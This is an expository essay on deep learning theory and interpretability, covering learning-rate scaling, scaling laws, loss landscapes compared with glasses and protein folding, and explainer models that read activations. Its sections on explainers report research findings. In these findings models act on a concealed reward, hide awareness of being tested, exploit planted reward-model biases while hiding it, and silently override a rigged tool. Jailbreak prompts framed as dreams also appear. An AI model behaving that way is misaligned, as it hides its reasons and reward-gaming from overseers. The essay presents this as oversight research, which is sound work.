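With the usual scaling, the best learning rate for a small network doesn't carry over to a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained networks of different widths to classify small images. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. On the largest network, the smallest network's best rate gave very bad results or made training diverge.

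They explain why with a linear network that has one input, n hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, and the output is the input times the sum of the n products uv. The incoming weights have a typical starting size of 1 and the outgoing ones of 1/√n. One step of gradient descent adds θu to each v, where θ depends on the error. This adds θu² to each product, and so about θn to the sum. The shift is therefore about 256θ in the narrow network and 8,192θ in the wide one.

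Yang and colleagues avoid this with a scheme called the maximal update parametrization. It starts the outgoing weights at about 1/n and gives them a learning rate n times smaller, which cancels the growth, and it rescales the other layers to match. In general, the theory writes a learning rate as

η = η₀ × (width)^c

and finds the exponent c by requiring that the hidden neurons keep adapting at a steady rate as the width goes to infinity. An experiment on a small network then supplies η₀.

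In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which is nearly 170 times larger. The resulting model beat the published scores for that version, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the main training run. They also tuned a 13-million-parameter model and used its settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, and again beat the published scores. These comparisons show that the transferred settings were good, but not that they were the best possible, because a full search at the larger size would have taken too much compute.

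This prediction about large networks needs no description of the data. But settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer. Only experiments with transformers supported transfer across depth and training time, whereas transfer across width also has a theoretical justification. Simon and colleagues add that the theory concerns infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

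The learning rate η also affects the curvature of the loss. If the loss were a parabola with curvature h, each step would multiply the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. For h above 2/η, every step would overshoot by more than the last. When networks train on their whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η and stays near there. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it would settle near 200. Theorists can explain why it stops there (overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions), but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

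### Scaling laws

The best-known regularity in deep learning is that, within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in the number of parameters and the amount of training data and computation. Simon and colleagues note that AI developers already use these scaling laws to decide how to divide their computing budgets.

However, people found these power laws by measurement. To forecast a large model's loss, they train smaller models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it. Theorists have proposed several explanations for the power laws, including the number of dimensions in the data and a power law in how often different skills are useful. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they mention recent progress.

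*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is part of that progress. It covers the case in which the amount of text is the bottleneck, and it needs two measurements. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with the distance n between them, which is described as n^(−β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the number of known preceding tokens, n, grows, which is described as n^(−γ).

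The argument then takes three steps:

- In a text of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P.
- The model can therefore only use tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
- The loss above the floor is the uncertainty left at that distance, so it falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. If β were exactly 1, training on a hundred times as much text would let the model use context ten times as long and cut the excess loss by slightly more than half.

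They trained transformers of two designs from scratch on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, and the predicted slopes closely matched the measured ones. In a stricter test than matching a single slope, they used β and γ to rescale the learning curves for different context lengths. The rescaled curves approximately coincided, as the theory predicts.

The formula has no adjustable parameters, but it still depends on trained models. There are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting words, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the best model they had trained. This does not make the test circular, because γ describes how one model's loss depends on context, while the prediction is about how loss depends on the amount of data. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false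 for shallow networks. Their experiments used two text collections and did not cover cases where model size or computing power limits performance.

Even an exact scaling law would predict only a model's average loss, not which mistakes it makes, because two models with the same loss can make different mistakes.

### The loss landscape as a glass

The loss as a function of all the weights forms a landscape, and theorists have borrowed models of glass to describe it. In 2015, Anna Choromanska and her colleagues related the loss of a simplified network to the energy of a spin glass, the same kind of magnet that folding theorists had used. Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, set out what the version they use assumes:

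- The inputs are independent random numbers.
- Each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the other paths.
- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed total, and all combinations of weights occur about equally often.
- The correct answers are random and have nothing to do with the inputs.

In such a model, most local minima have nearly the same loss as the best one, which would explain why training rarely ends at a high loss. Becker and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of weights, making a deep network deeper reduces the number of stationary points, where the slope is zero, and brings the minima closer together. They also found that lower minima are narrower. In many clusters of atoms, by contrast, the lowest minima have the widest basins.

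Most of these assumptions fail for a network that does useful work. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the inputs are not independent. A neuron that switches off closes every path through it. The random answers are the most serious problem, because a network can only memorize them, whereas real answers depend on the inputs. The model therefore resembles a random chain of amino acids, which lacks the systematic agreement that minimal frustration adds for proteins. In *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, Pei (2025) describes the match with spin glasses as established only for idealized networks, and notes that networks have no agreed counterpart to an order parameter, the quantity physicists use to distinguish a system's phases.

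Experiments give mixed support for comparing training to the behaviour of glasses. Glasses age, meaning they respond more slowly the longer they have existed. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) found ageing in realistic deep networks, but interpreted it as wandering near the bottom of the loss landscape, unlike the behaviour of the standard glass model. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that a network too small to fit its data keeps a loss above zero, much as tightly jammed particles keep some energy, while a large enough network can reach zero loss. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) found ageing in large networks as well, until their loss came close to its minimum, although the simplest version of the analogy implies that only the small networks should age.

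The picture of isolated deep traps, which describes a frozen random chain, fits large networks worst of all. Huang and Deng review evidence that separate training runs end in minima connected by curved paths of low loss. A theorem shows that for sufficiently large networks of a common type, all the best solutions form one connected region.

Temperature doesn't carry over well either. Most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step and so adds noise. Thermal noise in folding theory is the same in every direction, but training noise tends to be stronger where the landscape is steeper, and it changes with the weights. Huang and Deng therefore warn that a network may not settle into the thermal distribution, e^(−E/kT). Theoretical work they cite finds that, for a common type of loss, the time to escape from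 a minimum depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier, whereas in the thermal case it grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Formulas that assume the thermal distribution, such as the one for TG, therefore can't simply be reused.

### The loss landscape as a funnel

Hodas and Stinis (2018) used ideas from protein folding more directly in *Doing the impossible*. They pointed out that training has a version of Levinthal's problem, since no one could try every setting of millions of weights. They thought landscapes with local funnels were plausible because networks have so many equivalent minima.

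Hodas and Stinis trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and calculated how much the activity of the first hidden layer revealed about the activity of the last. Networks with a shortcut between these layers started with a high value and did most of their learning in a single pass through the data, though networks could also be accurate without a high value. Hodas and Stinis concluded that strong correlations between layers confine the weights to a much smaller region and make the search manageable. This may explain why shortcuts help, but the experiments did not measure a funnel, and a landscape without one could produce the same result.

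Part of the difficulty is that even protein research had no clear mathematical definition of "funnel", as Klemm and Flamm (2007) observed in *Funnels in Energy Landscapes*. They proposed one based on minima and the passes between them. Folding theorists can at least measure progress towards a known native state, but a network has no single state to measure progress towards, because swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each therefore has about 10^129 equivalent versions of every solution.

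Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, measured the landscapes of four small networks trained on MNIST, including one of this size. They trained each network from 75 random starts with stochastic gradient descent, and again with a quasi-Newton method, which also uses curvature. For each method they kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss, along with versions saved when the loss on new data was lowest. They picked 300 random pairs from each set and searched for the path with the lowest peak between the two solutions in each pair.

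In three of the four networks, the barriers between solutions were lower for stochastic gradient descent than for the quasi-Newton method. The quasi-Newton solutions were farther apart and reached a much lower training loss, but when training continued that far, they usually did worse on new data. The network with the lowest training loss was therefore usually not the best one, whereas under Anfinsen's hypothesis a protein's native state is the one with the lowest free energy.

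These results fit broad, connected valleys better than a single funnel. The measured barriers are upper limits, since a path with a lower barrier may exist, and the path search did not first match up equivalent neurons. According to Huang and Deng, other researchers who matched them found almost no barrier even along a straight line. Yu and Morozov also compared finished solutions, so their measurements don't show whether the landscape slopes steadily from a random start towards a solution, which is the main feature of a funnel. The networks had only tens of thousands of parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger networks.

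### Features and meaning

People who ask why a network behaves as it does usually want to know what it has learned. Researchers use the word "features" for the properties of the input that a network represents internally, but Simon and colleagues admit that the term has no agreed definition. For theorists of wide networks, learning features requires at least that the hidden neurons' responses to an example change during training. This criterion is precise, but it does not identify what the neurons now respond to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the features and circuits of particular trained networks, want features that people can recognize, but they have no precise definition of a feature.

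Simon and colleagues also expect that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. To show the difficulty, they suggest trying to write a formula that tells dogs from cats by pixel brightness. People trained networks for such tasks because they could not write the formula. A theory could predict how quickly a network will learn to tell dogs from cats without containing any description of a dog.

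They therefore propose a division of labour, with learning mechanics as the physics of networks and interpretability as their biology. Researchers could use the theory to test assumptions that interpretability relies on, such as the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity. Interpretability could in turn supply specific findings for the theory to explain. The proposal is reasonable, but so far it is mostly a plan, and it leaves interpretability researchers to explain any particular network.

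Huang and Deng say that no quantitative theory covers the crossover between lazy and rich training in networks of realistic width, and that a unified treatment of transformers at full scale is still an open problem. They expect a set of connected theories for different conditions rather than one universal theory.

### Objections to the programme

One objection that Simon and colleagues answer is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades and would have found it by now. They reply that deep learning only recently became successful enough to provide rich phenomena to study, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that a theory exists. Their better evidence is the successful prediction of how learning rates should scale.

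Critics also say that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account of such models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are already useful, citing the scaling of learning rates, new training algorithms and methods for tracing a model's output to particular training examples. This is convincing evidence that partial theories are useful, but it does not show that they will add up to a theory of the whole model.

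Others think the missing piece is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues reply that both kinds of theory are necessary, which concedes much of the point. In the linear network, the data determine the patterns and their strengths. In the derivation of scaling laws for language, the two exponents that determine the result are properties of the text. Without a description of the data, we could not use either theory to predict what a network will learn or how fast it will improve.

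Some sceptics say that all that matters is a model's high-level behaviour, such as its abilities and goals. Simon and colleagues compare the study of this behaviour to psychology. They consider it necessary too, but acknowledge that their own work is the furthest from it.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the main advances together with AI. That forecast could turn out wrong if AI progresses rapidly. Their other reply, which doesn't depend on the forecast, is that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves, unless they are willing to let the systems oversee one another.

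## Can one trained model explain another?

Instead of looking for a theory of a network, researchers can train a second model to explain the first. Jacob Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, set out a general plan for doing this. Steinhardt works at Transluce, a research group that studies how AI models behave. The plan has three steps:

- Choose a task with checkable answers that a model could do well only by learning something important about another network's internals. An example is predicting what the network will do after someone alters its internal values.
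- Train an AI assistant on a very large number of examples of this task.
- Make what the assistant has learned available to people, for instance by forcing it through a short list of readable concepts.

Such an assistant is an explainer model, which is a model trained to describe another model's internals or answer questions about them. Steinhardt presents the plan as a compromise between researchers who want to understand a network completely, starting from its smallest parts, and those who want tools for particular safety problems. The assistant should also improve with more data and computing power, in keeping with the bitter lesson.

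### Dictionaries of features

Explainer models usually work from activations, the lists of numbers that a language model's layers produce for each token. One activation can contain thousands of numbers, and nobody can read its meaning directly.

The best-known earlier tool is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation a as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

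Each direction d is a feature, and f is how strongly it is present. Training reduces the squared error of this sum while allowing only a few of the strengths, perhaps 16 or 50 out of tens of thousands, to be nonzero.

Training does not reveal what the features mean. Researchers usually collect the passages in which a feature is most active and have a language model write a label for it. They can test the label by checking how well another model uses it to predict where the feature is active in new text. Labels can still fail to describe what a feature represents. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) labelled a similar dictionary this way in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. When hidden instructions implied that a user was male, two of the relevant features had labels about the names Jeff and Luis.

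Researchers who do mechanistic interpretability by hand also trace how features combine to produce a particular output. Others can test the resulting account of the mechanism part by part, but each case takes a lot of skilled work. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". An explainer model answers in ordinary language, but it doesn't show how it arrived at the answer.

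### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainer models to answer a wide range of questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will explain, called the target. The researchers add a small set of new weights to the copy and train only those. Asking the oracle a question takes three steps:

- Run the target on some text and record its activations at one or more tokens, all from the same layer.
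- Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and the question. For three activations from a film review, it could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
- As the oracle processes the prompt, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, just after its second layer.

If h is the oracle's own activation and v is the recorded one, the result is

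h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition. This lets the same oracle handle activations of very different sizes. The oracle never receives the text that the target read.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. In roughly 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. These examples can come from any text and need no human labels. In some of the others, the oracle answers questions about the target's hidden instructions, such as what tone it has to adopt. In the rest, it answers yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a statement is true.

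The loss is the standard one for language models:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | question, activations, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. If that answer is the single token "Yes", the loss is 0.22 when the oracle gives it a probability of 0.8 and 2.30 when the oracle gives it a probability of 0.1. Training therefore favours correct answers, whether the oracle gets them from a deep property of the activations or from an easy clue.

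### Tests on unseen questions

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that concealed information, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from ordinary models. In one test, each of 20 target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target followed a coded instruction and concealed it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

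A third test used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracle received activations from a sentence containing only a person's name and had to give facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for the openly available models, up from 5 per cent without oracle training, and 35 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. These facts were not in the text, so the oracles must have got some of them from the activations. But the scores are low given that the openly available models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly.

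Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five layers, injected the activations more strongly, and trained the oracle partly on the target's own output. Together, these changes raised the score on AObench, a new set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

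Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but say the oracles became much easier to use, because their answers were less vague and contained fewer made-up details. The oracles still make things up often, and one remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers that agree. On the secret-word test, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. When the researchers required 8 of 10 answers to agree, 94.3 per cent of the agreed answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases met that requirement.

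### Explanations that pass through a bottleneck

The predictive concept decoder of Huang and colleagues builds a dictionary of 32,768 concepts into the explainer. An encoder reduces each activation to its 16 strongest concepts, and a decoder answers questions from these alone. Because the encoder does not receive the question, it has to keep information useful for many questions. The encoder and decoder first learn together to predict the next 16 tokens of web text, and the decoder then learns to answer questions on the target model's assumptions about its user.

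Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder recognized the dangerous request in 50 per cent of cases, while the other methods, including asking the target model directly, stayed below 30 per cent. The bottleneck can lose information. Removing it more than tripled the decoder's score on prompts that used another kind of trick.

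Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used ordinary language as the bottleneck. One model, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor R, receives only these paragraphs and has to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

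The two models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. After this step, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation among activations, and further training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent.

The method doesn't require a question, so it can reveal things that researchers would not have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. The method's main practical drawback is the computation it requires. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each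 activation, so describing every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Changing the model to test an explanation

If an explanation identifies something the model uses, changing that thing should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

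That result could partly come from putting the word "mouse" into the edited text. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the hidden instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the choice, though the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

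A hidden belief is harder to check because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The descriptions showed this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned it. When the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from awareness of being tested, the rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rate therefore seems to track the model's suspicion, but it is not the probability that the model assigns to being tested.

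### Predicting behaviour

Researchers can also ask an explainer about behaviour and compare its answer with what the target model did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from Transluce, introduces a version in which the explainer and the target have the same weights. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, to answer questions about its own behaviour as an assistant while in a separate "observer" role. They trained it on questions whose answers they could check against samples of that behaviour, and tested it on other problems, such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks.

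The results below use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be more honest | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
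| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The last two models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and were trained on the same examples, so their low scores suggest that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internal state. But they did much worse than the outside model that had no such training, so something else may have lowered their scores. When allowed to reason before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and an outside model reading the transcript scored 0.822.

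Other evidence is less favourable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite a test in which explainers had to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a method that used only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

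### Planted traits

Researchers rarely know the true explanation of a model's behaviour, so they also test explainers on models trained to have a known trait. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

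An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools. Even without access to the training data, the agent could use natural language autoencoders to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the general idea that connected them. One weakness of the result is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study.

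Planted traits may also be unusually easy to find. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) cites work suggesting that narrow training adds a strong, constant signal to a model's activations. Oracles are good at detecting such signals. When Jakkli and colleagues nudged a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. Karvonen and colleagues had tried to reduce this problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training of some of their target models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers planted the trait, so success with one such model may not carry over to another.

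### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, and most of an oracle's training consists of recovering those words. An oracle may therefore reconstruct the text and then guess the answer from it, as any language model could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model can pass a common test without access to the target's internals, and that explanations often reflected the explainer's own knowledge of the world.

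Jakkli and colleagues designed tests in which nearby words would not help the oracle. They gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a fact, then recorded activations over identical words in the model's reasoning. The activations could differ because the model had read different puzzles, but the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. They also asked the oracle whether a user's stated preference had influenced the model's answer, and its AUROC was at most 0.60. A probe, a simple classifier fitted to the same activations, reached 0.77, though that score is probably too high because the researchers tested the probe on its own training data.

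Bauer and colleagues reply that such tests underestimate the oracles, because oracles made from Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, and counting correct answers then hides what they have learned. On a similar test of flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time, but its AUROC was 0.83. This does not fully answer the criticism, since Jakkli and colleagues had already reported their result as an AUROC. Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle needs more than one activation for some questions. When they asked an oracle why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle's score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 with the last 50 activations instead of one. That was higher than Qwen3-8B's score from reading the full text.

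Bazzani and Mossing provide further evidence that explainers do more than repeat text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the period of a book, the age of a blogger and the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the activations contained knowledge that the model could not normally report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. Whether an explainer is useful therefore depends partly on how well the model it is compared with can interpret the text.

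### Questions outside the training data

An explainer can also fail when a question differs from its training questions. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle what number was about to appear. The oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369. On a problem about arranging plates, it described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Across a range of reasoning problems, 49.4 per cent of its answers were too vague to be useful.

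More varied training helps oracles. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on two sets of 400,000 examples. Those whose training included predicting nearby text did better on most tests, even though they saw fewer direct questions and answers. But when Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. So a probe is often the better choice for a known question with enough labelled examples, while an oracle lets researchers ask something new without collecting labels.

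A wrong explanation is hard to detect if the explainer sounds confident. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that some oracles' stated confidence gave almost no information about whether their answers were correct. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for specific concepts, and distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words. If an oracle doesn't report any hidden information, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

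### Is the explanation faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what happens inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle is itself a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. Training the oracle on checkable answers does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful, because many explanations can lead to the same correct prediction.

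Natural language autoencoders seem to offer a stricter test, since a description must contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right activation. "The tall man in the blue coat" can lead someone to the right guest at a party even if the coat is green. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

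The training results support this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant while reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of usefulness rose early in training, but some later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and for revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem.

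Researchers have several partial remedies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. The difference was too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but when they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training goal so that a description has to predict the range of activations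 compatible with it instead of a single one. This limited the growth of false claims in three families of models.

These remedies mostly deal with claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about a model's reasoning need separate evidence, and the concepts inside a predictive concept decoder can provide some. When Llama-3.1-8B wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the mistake.

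Mechanistic interpretability can provide similar checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 do a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. The researchers then checked this hypothesis with a slower method, using sparse autoencoder features to trace what had influenced the output. They confirmed it by finding that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and outweighed the tool's result.

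## Where does the comparison between proteins and trained networks hold?

The comparison works best for regularities shared by many proteins or by many networks. It works less well for AlphaFold's success, because AlphaFold learned from a large archive of correct structures, and no such archive exists for explanations of networks. Most of the evidence comes from studies of only proteins or only networks, so applying it to the other often requires inference.

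### Properties that do not depend on details

In *The Middle Way*, Laughlin, Pines, Wolynes and colleagues (2000) asked whether organized matter has general principles of its own, beyond the laws that govern its atoms. They call a property "protected" if, like ferromagnetism, it is reliably the same across systems that differ in their details. Physicists had found protected properties in very large collections of particles, and Laughlin and colleagues asked whether such properties also exist at intermediate sizes, such as that of a protein.

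Laughlin and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in proteins. Sequences that seem almost randomly related to one another can all fold into the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The average properties of partly folded chains also depend strongly on the fold and only weakly on the exact sequence. Laughlin and colleagues suggested that funnelled folding might itself be protected, but left this as a question.

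Simon and colleagues describe similar regularities in networks. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. Networks that start from different random weights often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity tends to grow as models get larger and better. But they cite recent work showing that this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

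Laughlin and colleagues did not discuss trained networks, so calling these regularities protected properties is an extrapolation. If it is correct, it supports the search for a general theory. It also implies a limit, because a property that all networks share can't be used to explain how one network differs from the rest.

Laughlin and colleagues also argued that nobody could compute a protein's structure and function from its sequence unless some principle protected the calculation from errors. They were sceptical of treating biology as a matter of organizing data. AlphaFold later learned from data to predict structure from sequence. It relied on the fact that related sequences keep the same fold, which is something like a protected property, so its success does not quite refute their argument. But its designers did not need a theory of why related sequences keep the same fold.

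### Visible weights, missing explanations

People could not see a protein's structure without an experiment, whereas anyone who has a network's file can read every weight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers know the system completely at the lowest level but do not understand it. They use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. For a network, people know the implementation almost completely but usually not the algorithm.

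By this reasoning, the atomic coordinates that AlphaFold supplied are more like a network's weights than like an explanation of the network. An explainer model starts with the weights and activations and has to explain how the parts work together, which is closer to explaining how a protein folds or does its job. This comparison, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not make, suggests that AlphaFold solved a different kind of problem from the one an explainer model has to solve.

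A network may also have many explanations that pass the same tests, whereas most proteins have one native state. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

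The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron that agreed with the neuron's activity. They found 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps when they changed the neurons' values. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

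The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are still toy networks, and large language models might be different, but Méloux and colleagues argue that someone would have to show why. They also point out that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict and control the network. Prediction and control would be enough for many purposes, but accepting several explanations makes it hard to say what the correct answer in an archive should be.

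### An archive of correct answers

Structural biologists could learn from the Protein Data Bank and use CASP to test their predictions against unpublished structures. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, report that researchers have built tests for finding circuits but have done little to test explanations of what a circuit's parts do.

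Khan and colleagues made a test from 84 small transformers with known mechanisms. Each network began as a short program, such as one that counts or sorts, which software converted into a transformer. Further training then made the weights look more natural without changing what each part did. Khan and colleagues used the original programs to label the roles of 163 components.

AI agents received the circuits and some examples of inputs and outputs. They had to propose what each component did and test the idea by changing the component's activity. The best agent put 79 per cent of components into the correct category out of five, and another identified the overall task 83 per cent of the time. Describing a component's particular role was harder, and the top score was 0.59 out of 1. The circuits were easy compared with those in a language model, averaging about two components each.

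Khan and colleagues left out two tasks based on a well-known circuit because the agents might have remembered the published explanation. CASP avoids this problem by using unpublished structures. A similar contest for networks would need experts to explain new circuits beforehand and keep their explanations secret.

Experts would first have to agree on which parts of the network to explain. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. An archive of such circuits would be hard to learn from, because the entries would partly reflect each researcher's choice of examples.

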